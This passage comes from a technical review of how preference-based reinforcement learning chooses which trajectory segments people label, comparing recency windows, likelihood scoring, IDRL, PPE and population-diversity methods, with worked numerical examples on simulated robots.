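However, Hu and colleagues average the next step's error over $d^\pi$ again at each repetition. This is valid if $d^\pi$ is stationary, meaning that it stays the same when every state in it moves one step forward. A robot walking with a steady gait nearly meets this condition, but an arm that reaches for a door, opens it and stops doesn't, because each step takes it closer to the end of the task.

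Without stationarity, the result depends on how one counts visits. *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) uses a common discounted form, which weights the probability of being in a state $k$ steps after the start by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. Under this weighting the inequality can fail. Suppose a policy passes through a fixed sequence of different states and the reward model is wrong only at the 200th. That error affects the values of all 200 states up to that point, so the average value error is $200\epsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the inequality allows at most $100\epsilon$.

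The inequality does hold if every step of a fixed-length episode counts equally and values include only rewards up to the episode's end. An error at one step then adds at most $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ times its size to the total over that step and all earlier ones. Counting steps equally is also closer to what happens when a program cuts segments from anywhere in an episode. Hu and colleagues' conclusion is therefore sound in the setting where they apply it, but their proof as written needs either stationarity or the equal-counting argument.

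A large value error may not change what an agent does. Labels don't fix the absolute level of the rewards, so a reward model may rate every step 10 too high. The values would then be about 1,000 too high, but the agent would choose exactly the same actions. Its choices depend on which action has the higher value, and a bound on the average error reveals little about that.

The bound also allows for labels on old behaviour to reduce $\epsilon$. The reward model predicts similar rewards for similar states, so a label on a fall by an earlier policy may well improve its prediction for a stumble by the current one.

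The bound's most important limitation is that it covers only the current policy. Training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model rates highly, including behaviour it overrates. Suppose the model gives a reward of 1 for sliding along on the back, which should get 0, and the current policy does this in 0.1% of its steps. The mistake adds 0.001 to $\epsilon$ and 0.1 to the limit on the value error. If the next policy slides in half of its steps, the same mistake adds 0.5 to $\epsilon$ and 50 to the limit.

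Fresh segments are well suited to correcting this kind of mistake. Once the robot spends half its time sliding, the next labelling session will include many clips of sliding, and people can rank them below other clips. Labelling an old segment might have prevented the mistake, but the robot recovers as long as some of the labelling budget remains.

The opposite mistake, underrating a good behaviour, is harder to correct. The policy avoids the behaviour, so it doesn't appear in recent segments and nobody can label it as good. In a maze used by Driss and colleagues, four initial labels led the reward model to favour the upper left, which was the wrong place to go. QPA was still stuck there after 20 labels, while one member of their population of agents found the way out.

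Old segments would have helped in the maze only if the agent had once taken the right path. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that searching the whole replay buffer finds good behaviour only by chance. In their locomotion tests, drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer made the agent worse. But they judge a label by how much it helps the current policy, and that standard can be too narrow. They illustrate misalignment with a robot that is trying to pick up blocks while the overseer tells it not to harm people. That advice doesn't improve the robot's grip, but it could be the most valuable label in the set if a later policy starts swinging the arm near someone.

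### Choosing queries that separate good policies

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method called IDRL, in which a query is worth asking if the answer helps to decide which of several plausible policies is best. Recency is not part of this criterion.

Their example is a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. It has four moves, and walls block some of the routes, which leaves two policies that could be the best. Both pick up the cherry and neither can get the pear as well. Suppose one also gets the apple and the other the corn:

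| Food | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Apple | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corn | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Pear | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A method that tries to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four foods. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, because the other two can't change its decision. In general, the difference between two policies' expected returns is

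$$G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2) = \sum_s \left( f^{\pi_1}(s) - f^{\pi_2}(s) \right) r(s)$$

where $f^{\pi}(s)$ is how often a policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted, and $r(s)$ is the reward there. States that both policies visit equally often drop out.

The freshness rule is wrong in both directions in this example. If the robot currently follows policy 1, a label on the cherry is useless even though the cherry is within the robot's visitation distribution. The robot does have to ask about the corn, which is outside that distribution.

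To apply the criterion, the program needs a reward model that gives a probability distribution over reward functions. It draws several reward functions from this distribution and trains a policy on each to get candidates for the best policy. It then finds the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain, and asks the query that should reduce this uncertainty most. Queries can come from any source, including the current policy, the candidate policies or a separate exploration policy.

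The clearest test of the idea used a fixed source of segments. A simulated swimming or four-legged robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. All the clips came from a noisy exploration policy that travelled the whole corridor, and a scripted expert rated single clips instead of comparing pairs. The table gives the regret after 20 queries, which is how far the resulting policy's return falls short of the best one:

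| Selection rule | Swimmer | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most informative about the reward overall | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, new candidate policies for every query | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies trained once at the start | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL was far better than the alternatives, although none of the segments came from the current policy. Its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall, which supports Hu and colleagues' view that accuracy everywhere is the wrong aim. The selection rule also produced something like freshness by itself, picking segments near the robot's starting point early on and segments further along the corridor as the learned policy advanced. Using outdated candidate policies removed much of the advantage, so IDRL depends on up-to-date information about which policies might be best, rather than on recently recorded segments.

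Results were less consistent on eight standard simulated control tasks with a neural-network reward model and 1,400 scripted comparisons. IDRL was better on average. It clearly helped with a hopping robot, made no real difference for a two-legged walker, and did worse than random choice for a running robot. It drew its queries from new rollouts of the current policy and three candidate policies. Leaving out the candidates' rollouts usually made results worse, though it improved them for the swimmer. So in most tasks, behaviour from outside the current policy was worth labelling. None of that behaviour was old, so the experiments are not evidence for searching the replay buffer.

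Yang and colleagues have a similar aim for fixed datasets, but they estimate values from recorded data. Lindner and colleagues train whole policies to find out what is plausible, which takes a lot of computing time. Their corridor experiments took about 40 hours, compared with two to three for the simpler rules. Training the candidates only once reduced the 40 hours to 20 for the swimmer and 10 for the four-legged robot. The control tasks took about 80 hours on one graphics processor instead of 20, because the program trained four policies.

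At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, a person could answer all 1,400 comparisons in about 70 minutes to two hours. Sixty extra hours of computing is a lot to spend on making better use of so little labelling time. The extra computing makes more sense if only a scarce expert can judge the clips and environment steps are easy to obtain, the situation Lindner and colleagues assume.

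## Deciding how close to the current policy a segment must be

A program that favours current behaviour needs a test of what counts as current. Hu and colleagues use age, so a segment qualifies if it comes from one of the agent's latest trajectories. Other researchers use likelihood, meaning how probable a trajectory's actions are under the current policy. The two tests often agree because a policy usually changes gradually. They disagree when the policy changes quickly, when it returns to earlier behaviour, or when the candidate pool contains recordings that didn't come from the agent.

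### Counting back from the latest trajectory

Like the replay buffer, a recent window is a first-in, first-out queue, but it holds only $N$ trajectories. It needs almost no computation, and $N$ is the only parameter the programmer has to choose.

Hu and colleagues tried windows of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories on several simulated locomotion tasks, and smaller windows generally did better. On Quadruped-run, a window of 50 brought no improvement, which they attributed to trajectories from policies too unlike the current one. But a window of five was not reliably better than one of ten. They suspect that segments from a very small window tend to look alike, which makes comparing them less informative, and they recommend a window of ten.

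Some arithmetic supports this explanation. If the program picks a trajectory for each clip independently, both clips in a query come from the same trajectory one time in five when $N$ is 5, and one time in 50 when $N$ is 50. A session with many queries can also need more steps than a small window holds. The four-legged robot needs 10,000 steps of clips per session, but five trajectories contain only 5,000, so each step would appear twice on average. The two-legged walker needs only 1,000 steps per session, so the same window would be large enough.

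In QPA's algorithm, the window supplies the segments for labelling and, until the labels run out, half of the steps the agent trains on. Reducing $N$ from 50 to 5 means that this half comes from the agent's last 5,000 steps instead of its last 50,000, so the test doesn't isolate the window's effect on the labels. A different window may work best for someone who adopts only the query rule.

On all three of their robot-arm tasks, Hu and colleagues used larger windows. The table compares these with the labelling schedule, assuming Meta-World's standard limit of 500 steps per episode:

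| Task | Trajectories in window | Steps in window | Steps between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Cheetah | 10 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Quadruped | 10 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Humanoid | 10 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Door-unlock | 30 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Drawer-open | 30 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Door-open | 60 | 30,000 | 5,000 |

"Recent" means different things in these rows. For the four-legged robot, every segment is newer than the previous labelling session. On Door-open, five sixths of the window is older than the previous session, and the program has refitted the reward model at least five times since the agent produced the oldest trajectories.

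The larger windows probably add variety. The door or drawer starts in a different position in each episode, so ten trajectories would show the labeller only ten positions. An arm also usually opens a door once per episode, whereas a walking robot repeats its stride many times. However, a window of 60 isn't much stricter than the baseline's pool of 100, so the Door-open results are weak evidence for or against recency.

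A fixed $N$ also doesn't adjust for how fast the policy is changing. Ten trajectories may span a complete change of gait soon after the first labels arrive, but hardly any change once the robot runs well. Short episodes can also make the window too small. If each episode ends when a hopping robot falls after 100 steps, ten trajectories hold only 1,000 steps. Setting the window in steps instead of trajectories avoids this.

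### Scoring trajectories by likelihood

In *DUO*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) keep all of the agent's trajectories in the pool but favour those the current policy would be more likely to produce. They consider this more principled than selecting by recency, because it can select old trajectories that are still relevant.

For each trajectory $\tau$, the program feeds the stored states to the current policy $\pi$, looks up the log-probability of each stored action, and adds up the results:

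$$O(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

It then converts this score to a z-score, which is the distance from the average score in standard deviations. It sets negative z-scores to zero and samples trajectories in proportion to what remains:

$$P(\tau) \propto \max\left(0, \frac{O(\tau) - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the buffer. The program cuts random segments from the sampled trajectories and pairs them. Further filters keep pairs that are uncertain and varied.

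Suppose the buffer holds five trajectories. Their average score is −800 and the standard deviation is about 341:

| Trajectory | Score | z-score | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1200 | −1.17 | 0 |
| B | −1000 | −0.59 | 0 |
| C | −900 | −0.29 | 0 |
| D | −700 | 0.29 | 1/7 |
| E | −200 | 1.76 | 6/7 |

The program can draw only D and E, and it usually draws E. C is only 200 points behind D, but the program never draws it because it falls below the average. If the program picks a trajectory for each clip independently, both clips come from the same trajectory in 37 queries out of 49, or about 76%. With a window of the five most recent trajectories, the figure is 20%. A likelihood score can therefore reduce variety as much as a very small window does, even when the buffer is large.

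It can also do the opposite. If A scored −10,000 instead of −1,200, the average would drop to −2,560. The other four trajectories would all be above it, with chances of 21%, 22%, 25% and 32%, so the program would hardly favour current behaviour. Such low scores are plausible, since 1,000 actions that each have a log-likelihood 8 below the maximum would lower a trajectory's score by 8,000. A few trajectories from early in training could have this effect.

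The rule's strictness thus depends on how the scores are spread. If they followed a bell curve, the program could draw about half of the trajectories. Some would be more likely to be drawn than others, so the draws would be as varied as uniform draws from about 32% of the buffer. After 300,000 steps in 1,000-step episodes, that would be equivalent to a pool of 95 trajectories, compared with ten in QPA's usual window.

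### Results of likelihood-based selection

Feng and colleagues removed each part of DUO in turn to see what it contributed. They report that performance suffered without the on-policy sampling, and also without either of the other filters. This supports giving some preference to likely trajectories, but the experiment didn't compare that with sampling from a recent window.

The comparison between DUO and QPA tested each method as a whole, using a scripted teacher and five runs per task. DUO finished ahead on two of three locomotion tasks, slightly behind on Cheetah-run, and ahead on three of four robot-arm tasks. On the fourth, Door-open, all the methods finished about level, but DUO learned faster and needed only about 2,760 labels, while the others used almost their whole label budget. When the scripted teacher sometimes gave wrong answers, QPA did slightly better on Quadruped-walk.

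These results favour DUO as a whole, but it differs from QPA in much more than its definition of "current". DUO uses three reward models and filters its queries, whereas QPA uses one and also changes the agent's replay. DUO's labelling also goes on for longer, because its filters leave a varying number of queries in each session. When Feng and colleagues extended the other methods' schedules to match on Quadruped-walk, all of them improved, but DUO still did best. The longer schedule therefore does not fully explain DUO's advantage, which could still come from the filters. Testing the definition itself would take an experiment that replaces a recent window with a likelihood score and changes nothing else.

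Heo et al. also sample queries by policy likelihood in their method, PoLiCER, and report that it consistently outperformed existing methods on locomotion and robot-arm tasks. The method selectively resets the reward model and value function as well, so the overall result doesn't show the effect of the sampling rule alone either.

Their reason for adding the resets matters for how strict a test should be. They warn that relying on policy-aligned queries alone can make the guidance too local: the models overfit to early labels, and the agent overestimates how good its behaviour is. A recent window presumably carries the same risk, since it also concentrates labels on what the agent is doing now.

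### Where age and likelihood disagree

Suppose a walking robot's gait gets worse after a poor refit of the reward model and then recovers. A window of the last ten trajectories may contain mostly the bad gait, while selecting by likelihood can also pick out segments of the good gait from before the refit. The benefit is limited because, if the current policy has returned to that gait, its next few trajectories will show it too.

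Selecting by likelihood has a clearer advantage when events are rare. If the robot stumbles in one episode out of 50, a window of ten episodes has about an 82% chance of containing no stumble. A buffer of 300 episodes would contain about six, and the program could favour the ones in which the robot recovered as it would under the current policy.

Age is also little use for recordings made by a person or another agent, since a recording made yesterday may be nothing like the agent's own behaviour. *Adaptive Replay Buffer* (Song, Lee and Park, 2025) addresses this problem for agents that learn first from a fixed dataset and then by acting. Its method measures how closely each trajectory matches the current policy's behaviour and weights it accordingly when choosing training data. The method uses this score only for replay, but a program could compute such a score once and use it for labelling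 too.

Against these advantages, a likelihood score has several weaknesses that a window doesn't share.

**DUO's score barely reflects whether the policy would reach a state.** The score covers a whole trajectory, so it includes the actions that led to each situation, but a few improbable actions can have little effect on a long sum. Suppose an earlier policy threw the robot to the floor with ten actions, each of which lowers the score by 8, and the robot then spent the remaining 990 steps getting up and walking exactly as it would under the current policy. The fall lowers the score by 80, which is small beside the 500 that separates D from E in the example. Yet those ten actions together are now $e^{80}$ times less likely than the policy's preferred ones, so the robot would practically never end up on the floor that way. The labeller could still get a clip of it getting up, and scoring each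 segment separately wouldn't prevent that.

A trajectory's log-likelihood score depends on how random the policy's actions are (the policy's entropy), which can vary from state to state. Suppose the current policy has just produced two 1,000-step trajectories by moving a single joint, with normally distributed actions whose standard deviation is 0.2 in one and 0.5 in the other. On average, they will score about 190 and −726. (A score can be positive because probability densities for continuous actions can exceed 1.) Both trajectories are equally current, but the less random one scores over 900 points higher. An agent may well act more randomly in situations it hasn't mastered, in which case the score would steer labels away from some of the situations that need them. Subtracting the average log-likelihood of the policy's own actions in each state could correct for this.

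A fixed cut-off would admit much more old behaviour when the policy is more random. An action 0.8 away from the policy's average is about 3,000 times less likely than the average action if the standard deviation is 0.2, but only 3.6 times less likely if it is 0.5. DUO's z-scores reduce this problem because they compare trajectories with one another.

A trajectory's total log-likelihood under the current policy depends on its length. A trajectory of 100 steps that averages −2 per step scores −200, while one of 1,000 steps that averages −0.7 scores −700. The rule therefore prefers the shorter one, although its actions are less likely on average. If episodes end when the robot falls, the rule may select mostly early falls for labelling. Dividing each score by the number of steps removes this bias, and doesn't change the ranking when all episodes have the same length.

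The scores go out of date as the policy changes, so the program has to score the whole buffer again before each labelling session. This takes little computing for small networks. After 300,000 steps with the four-legged robot, rescoring takes about 300 passes through the policy in batches of 1,024 steps, while an agent that updates once per step makes 30,000 updates between sessions. By the end of labelling, the humanoid needs almost 1,000 passes for every 5,000 updates, though a scoring pass takes less computing than a training update. Rescoring could take significant computing for a policy that processes camera images.

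Little evidence separates the two tests, so a recent window is the more sensible default for an agent that learns from its own experience. Ten trajectories is a reasonable starting point for steady movements such as walking, and tasks with varied starting positions probably need more. Likelihood is worth the extra work if the pool includes outside recordings or the policy swings between behaviours. It can also be used to check a window. If the oldest trajectories score far below the newest after correcting for length and randomness, the window is probably too long.

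Matching the current policy as closely as possible may not be the right aim, because the policy is about to change. Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, point out that policy improvement depends on the states the updated policy will visit, which are unknown during training. The usual solution is to keep updates small, and they explore an alternative that allows larger ones. Their paper isn't about labelling, but a reward model faces a similar difficulty. Labels that cover only what the robot does now don't test the slightly longer stride it will try next.

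*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar idea to labelling. According to its analysis, reward model errors on behaviour close to the current policy directly misguide the policy's updates. Part of its solution is to make the agent explore behaviour near the current policy that the agent's experience covers poorly. A segment slightly outside the policy's usual behaviour may therefore be more useful than a typical one, which is a reason not to make either test as strict as possible.

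## Mixing old and new segments

If people label only segments of the agent's current behaviour, the reward model isn't trained for what the agent does next. A programmer can guard against this by reserving some labels for other segments, which improves coverage. Coverage is how much of the behaviour that matters, now or later in training, is represented in the labelled segments. This leaves fewer labels for the agent's current behaviour.

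### A calculation with two kinds of behaviour

Suppose a walking robot's policy spends 95% of its steps on flat ground (region A) and 5% climbing a kerb (region B), and people can give 100 labels. Assume that each label concerns one region, and that the reward model's error in a region is $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ labels there, the rate at which averaging usually reduces random error. The error that matters to the policy weights each region by the share of time $w$ spent in it:

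$$E = \frac{w_A}{\sqrt{n_A}} + \frac{w_B}{\sqrt{n_B}}$$

The table shows this error for three ways of dividing the labels, both now and after the policy has moved to spending 20% of its time in A and 80% in B:

| Labels on A and B | Error now | Error after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 95 and 5 | 0.120 | 0.378 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.117 | 0.201 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.141 | 0.141 |

Even for the current policy, the error is lowest when each region's labels are proportional to $w^{2/3}$ rather than to the policy's time there. This gives a split of about 88 to 12 and an error of 0.116. Dividing labels in proportion to time puts too many on flat ground, where the 95th label changes very little, and too few on the kerb, where the sixth still changes a lot.

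After the policy moves, the proportional split has more than three times its earlier error. The even split has the same error wherever the policy goes, but at the start its error is about a fifth higher than that of the 80/20 split. If the programmer has to fix the split in advance, 80/20 is better than 95/5 whether or not the policy moves, and 50/50 has a lower expected error than 80/20 if the chance of the move is above about 29%.

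Mixing helps here only if the extra labels are on B. Old segments in the buffer may instead show the robot rolling on the floor, which neither the present policy nor the later one does. If 20 labels go to rolling and the other 80 are divided according to where the policy spends its time, flat ground gets 76 and the kerb gets four. The error is then 0.134 now and 0.423 after the move, both worse than with no mixing. Old segments help only if they show situations the policy will encounter later, and drawing at random from the buffer does not select for these.

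Continued labelling also produces some mixing on its own. Suppose people give 50 labels before the move and 50 after it, in proportion to what the policy is doing at the time. On average, the labelled set ends up with 57.5 labels on A and 42.5 on B, and the error after the move is 0.149, nearly as low as with an even split. But between the move and the second session, the agent trains with an error of 0.535, compared with 0.200 if the first 50 labels had been evenly split. So deliberate mixing matters most when sessions are far apart, when the labels run out while the policy is still changing, or when a bad reward model keeps the policy from moving at all.

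The formula exaggerates all these gaps, because a neural network that learns about walking on flat ground will usually learn something about kerbs too.

### Sending a share of the queries to the whole buffer

Hu and colleagues tested two variants of QPA that drew 20% or 50% of their queries from the entire replay buffer and the rest from the recent window. Performance declined on their simulated locomotion tasks.

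This is the most direct evidence against mixing, but it doesn't show that old labels are harmful or useless. With the two-legged robots' usual budget of 100 labels, the variants would replace 20 or 50 fresh labels with labels from the buffer. If the replacements added nothing, the 20% variant would be equivalent to a run with 80 labels. QPA did worse on Walker-walk with 60 labels than with 100, so we would expect a decline even if the old labels did no harm. The experiment is good evidence that a random label from the buffer is less useful than a fresh one. Testing whether it is useful at all would require comparing 80 fresh labels with the same 80 plus 20 old ones.

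The choice of tasks also works against old segments. When a robot is learning to run faster, its earlier attempts won't include the faster gait it needs to learn next, so in the calculation the buffer contains plenty of region C and hardly any of region B. Old segments could be more useful in a task with stages, for example if an arm once opened a drawer by accident and then went back to pushing at the handle. QPA may add to the disadvantage because it emphasises recent steps in training, so better rewards on old behaviour affect less of its training than they would in PEBBLE.

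Hu and colleagues distinguish between exploring with the policy, which means trying new actions, and exploring with the queries, which means asking people about remote parts of the buffer. They don't object to the first. QPA's underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic, rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random, and when they removed this reward, the results suggested that it was important to QPA's performance. The randomness takes the agent into new situations, which enter the recent window and are then judged by people, so all of the labels go to evaluating what the agent has discovered.

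### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

*Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* raises what looks like the opposite concern, that methods for choosing informative queries neglect how little behaviour the labelled set covers. In its analysis, reward models fitted to a fixed labelled set were reliable on trajectories like the labelled ones but less reliable on unfamiliar ones that the policy produced by exploring.

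The paper's method, PPE, has two parts. The first is the exploration near the current policy mentioned earlier. Driss and colleagues say this is guided by out-of-distribution detection, which estimates whether a piece of behaviour is unlike the data collected so far. The second, the mixture distribution query, divides the labels between familiar and unfamiliar trajectories. Driss and colleagues say they include familiar trajectories to keep the reward model accurate on behaviour it already handles well.

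Hu and colleagues warn against labelling behaviour outside the distribution, and PPE seeks it out. But they are talking about different distributions. For Hu and colleagues, it is the current policy's visitation distribution, while for PPE it is the distribution of the labelled set. A segment can be inside one and outside the other:

| | Similar to labelled segments | Unlike any labelled segment |
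|---|---|---|
| **The current policy does it** | The robot's usual stride, labelled last session | A longer stride that has just appeared |
| **The current policy doesn't do it** | Early falls that people have already ranked | A crawl that the robot tried once and nobody labelled |

Hu and colleagues advise against labelling segments from the bottom row. PPE targets the right-hand column, mainly the part close to the current policy. Both approaches favour labelling the longer stride, and neither gives much reason to label more early falls. When QPA's variants drew queries from the whole buffer, they mostly added segments from the bottom row, so their poor results are not evidence against PPE's mixture.

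QPA and PPE still conflict over which segments to label. QPA's window takes whatever the agent has done lately, without checking whether people have already labelled something similar, so once the gait has settled, most queries will be about the usual stride. PPE moves some of those labels to less familiar behaviour and changes the agent's exploration to produce it. Some of this behaviour will be slightly outside what the policy would do on its own, which Hu and colleagues would consider a drawback.

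In *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work that was closer to QPA, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used what they called a policy-aligned query mechanism to concentrate labels near the current policy. They also found that encouraging diversity in the feedback made labels substantially more useful. So policy alignment and diversity can work together, provided the diverse segments are close to the current policy.

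The 2025 paper reports that PPE used labels and environment steps more efficiently than the baselines on continuous control tasks. This result combines the effects of exploration and query selection, so adopting only the query mixture may give a smaller gain.

In *PrefPI* (2026), which is about steering a policy into behaviour outside its original repertoire, the phrase has another meaning, with old and new defined relative to the initial policy. The paper notes that a policy may discover behaviour that people would prefer but that a reward model fitted only to the initial trajectories can't evaluate reliably. *PrefPI* therefore collected 50 newly labelled trajectories at every iteration for two methods that depend on a reward model. This is mixing over time, as in the two-session calculation, and no query has to return to old behaviour.

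### Comparing a new segment with an old one

So far, the mixture has been a matter of how many labels each kind of behaviour gets. But a label is a comparison, so it also matters whether the two segments come from the same period. Suppose people have compared two old falls with each other and two new strides with each other. The table gives the true total reward of each segment and the totals that two reward models predict:

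| Segment | True total | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: bad fall | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Old: mild fall | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| New: short stride | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| New: long stride | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Both models give a 73% probability that a person prefers the mild fall to the bad one, and the same probability that a person prefers the long stride to the short one. The labels fit both models equally well, and more labels of the same two kinds would never distinguish them. Yet an agent trained on model 2 would learn to fall. Comparing the mild fall with the short stride would distinguish the models, because model 1 gives a 98% probability that a person prefers the stride, while model 2 gives 5%.

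*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a criterion that leads to such pairs. Its method keeps track of all the reward functions consistent with the answers so far and samples several of them to generate trajectories. The person compares only pairs for which at least two of the remaining reward functions imply different answers, so either answer eliminates some of those functions. In the example, comparing the two falls again would eliminate neither model, while comparing a fall with a stride is certain to eliminate one if the person answers according to the true reward.

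This matters for programs that label only fresh segments. On the two-legged robots, QPA's window is shorter than the gap between sessions, so every query compares segments from a single period. The labelled set contains old and new behaviour, but how the network scores one relative to the other depends on behaviour that persists between sessions and on the network's tendency to score similar states similarly. That is often enough, because gaits change gradually and an early session may include both falling and standing, but it is less reliable after an abrupt change in behaviour.

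Mixing whole queries, as Hu and colleagues did, does little to address this because it rarely pairs a new segment with an old one. When the robot has completed 200 trajectories and the window holds the latest ten, two segments drawn at random from the buffer have about a 9.5% chance of being one new and one old. In the 20% variant, such pairs make up less than 2% of all queries. If the program instead drew each segment separately, with a 20% chance of taking an old one, 32% of queries would compare new with old, 64% new with new, and 4% old with old.

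A third of the queries is probably too many, however. Once the reward model has learned that strides are better than falls, the answer to such a comparison is predictable. If one answer has a 98% probability, the label provides about 0.14 bits of information on average, compared with one bit when both answers are equally likely. A few comparisons between old and new segments in each session, chosen where the reward models' predictions differ, would link the two periods without using many labels. They should also be quick to answer, because a fall and a stride are easy to tell apart.

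### Getting variety from fresh behaviour

Old segments are one source of contrast, but an agent can also produce contrast deliberately. Ni and colleagues do this in SENIOR with a bonus for exploring states that people seem to like and the agent has rarely visited. For each state $p$, the program estimates how densely the preference data cluster around it, $\hat f_P(p)$, and how densely the agent's own experience does, $\hat f_E(p)$. It then takes the ratio:

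$$g(p) = \frac{\hat f_P(p)}{\hat f_E(p)}$$

Suppose three states have these densities:

| State | Preference data | Agent's experience | Ratio | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the handle | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 |
| Above the table | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Beside the door | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.33 |

The last column rescales the ratio so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The agent adds the bonus to its predicted reward with a weight that shrinks exponentially during training, so it explores more at the start. The bonus draws the agent back to promising states it has neglected, and segments from those states then become available for queries. It gives the agent little reason to visit a state that is missing from the preference data, even a good one. PPE's exploration is designed to reach those missing states, so the two methods add different kinds of segments to the candidate pool.

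Driss and colleagues use several policies at once. One of them, the anchor, maximises the predicted reward and nothing else, and they regard it as equivalent to the agent that QPA would train. The others share the same reward model but get a bonus for being distinguishable. A separate network, the discriminator, looks at a state and estimates which policy produced it. Policy $i$ then maximises

$$\hat r(s,a) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s)$$

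where $q(i \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to policy $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus. With three policies, a state that all of them visit equally gives a bonus term of $\log(1/3) \approx -1.10$. A state that the discriminator attributes to the right policy with 90% probability gives $-0.11$, so each policy has a reason to go where the others don't.

A policy could earn the discriminator's bonus by doing something distinctive but useless. To prevent this, the policy gets the bonus only while its predicted reward is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the anchor's. If $\alpha$ were 0.8 and the anchor averaged 500, a policy that fell below 400 would go back to maximising predicted reward alone. The labeller then compares segments from different policies. The segments in each pair are recent but still differ from each other, which may not be true of segments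 from a single agent's window.

An ordinary ensemble of reward models did not produce the same variety when Driss and colleagues tested it. They kept the population of policies but replaced the diversity bonus with a separate reward model for each policy, drawn from the ensemble. The result behaved much like QPA. The reward models had ended up so similar that the policies trained on them took overlapping routes. A population of policies therefore also needs something to keep its members different, such as the diversity bonus.

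The experiments compared the full method with single-agent methods, including PEBBLE and QPA, on locomotion and navigation tasks. The scripted teacher gave inconsistent answers when two trajectories had nearly equal returns, as a tired or uncertain person might. This made the single-agent methods substantially worse, while the population of agents was considerably more robust. The result is consistent with the explanation that a population gives the teacher clearer choices, and with QPA's poor scores in the navigation task with four to eight labels.

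All of this evidence comes from simulated feedback. The method is most attractive when environment steps are easy to collect and labels are very scarce. The performance condition also relies on the learned reward, so if the reward model badly underrates a behaviour, a policy that tries it will lose its bonus and return to the others. In the maze described earlier, one member of the population found the way out, but the method does not guarantee this.

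### Exploring before the first label

Theorists have studied the more ambitious plan of collecting varied trajectories before anyone labels anything. The usual starting point is a linear reward: each segment has a known list of features $\phi(\sigma)$, and its total reward is a weighted sum $\theta \cdot \phi(\sigma)$ with unknown weights $\theta$. A comparison then provides information about $\theta$ only along the difference between the two segments' features. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are these differences for the labelled queries, then the uncertainty about the reward in any direction $x$ is, up to a constant,

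$$\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1} x}, \qquad V = \sum_{k=1}^n x_k x_k^\top$$

The two-region calculation is the simplest case. If all comparisons in region A have the difference (1, 0) and all those in region B have (0, 1), then $V$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $n_A$ and $n_B$, and the uncertainties are $1/\sqrt{n_A}$ and $1/\sqrt{n_B}$. Experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing measurements, has rules for picking the $x_k$. One rule minimises the largest uncertainty over all directions, and here it gives the even split. It makes sense when you don't yet know which policy will turn out best.

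The formula also shows why exploration has to come first. If no available pair of segments differs in some direction, no choice of queries can reduce the uncertainty in that direction.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) turn this into an algorithm in *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?*. The agent first gathers exploratory trajectories without any feedback, and people then compare pairs of them. The analysis assumes a linear reward and allows unknown environment dynamics if they have a suitable structure, such as a linear or low-rank one. Under these assumptions, the algorithm learns a near-optimal policy with fewer labels than earlier theoretical methods. Separating the two stages would suit a project whose labellers are available for only one afternoon.

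In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) alternate between the two instead. Their algorithm explores by randomising its reward estimate and following policies that are good for the randomised versions. An improved version collects a batch of trajectory pairs and uses experimental design to pick the ones worth showing, so that several people can label at once. They prove that the policy improves towards the best one if the algorithm can use a reinforcement-learning routine that finds a good policy for any given reward.

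Exploration for its own sake can still waste labels. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), a theoretical study motivated by language models, examines algorithms that explore optimistically, favouring options that might turn out to be very good. It proves that such algorithms can keep choosing comparisons that leave the important uncertainties unresolved, so their losses keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds for an exponentially long time. It proposes directing queries at the reward differences most relevant to improving the policy. This approach is close to the position Lindner and colleagues reached with IDRL, and is more selective than covering every direction equally.

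Agnihotri and Jain (2025) analyse a different mixture, in which the learner starts with a stored set of comparisons and then explores online solely to identify the best policy. They treat the online exploration as essential because the stored comparisons may be biased, out of distribution, or from a poor rater. These comparisons are already labelled, so using them requires no new labels, whereas a practitioner with a replay buffer has to get a label for each old segment they use.

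Xie and colleagues prove a bound on the number of labels that does not require a linear reward. If every answer is correct, their method needs at most on the order of

$$\zeta \left( d \log \zeta + \log \frac{\log (1/\epsilon)}{\delta} \right) \log \frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

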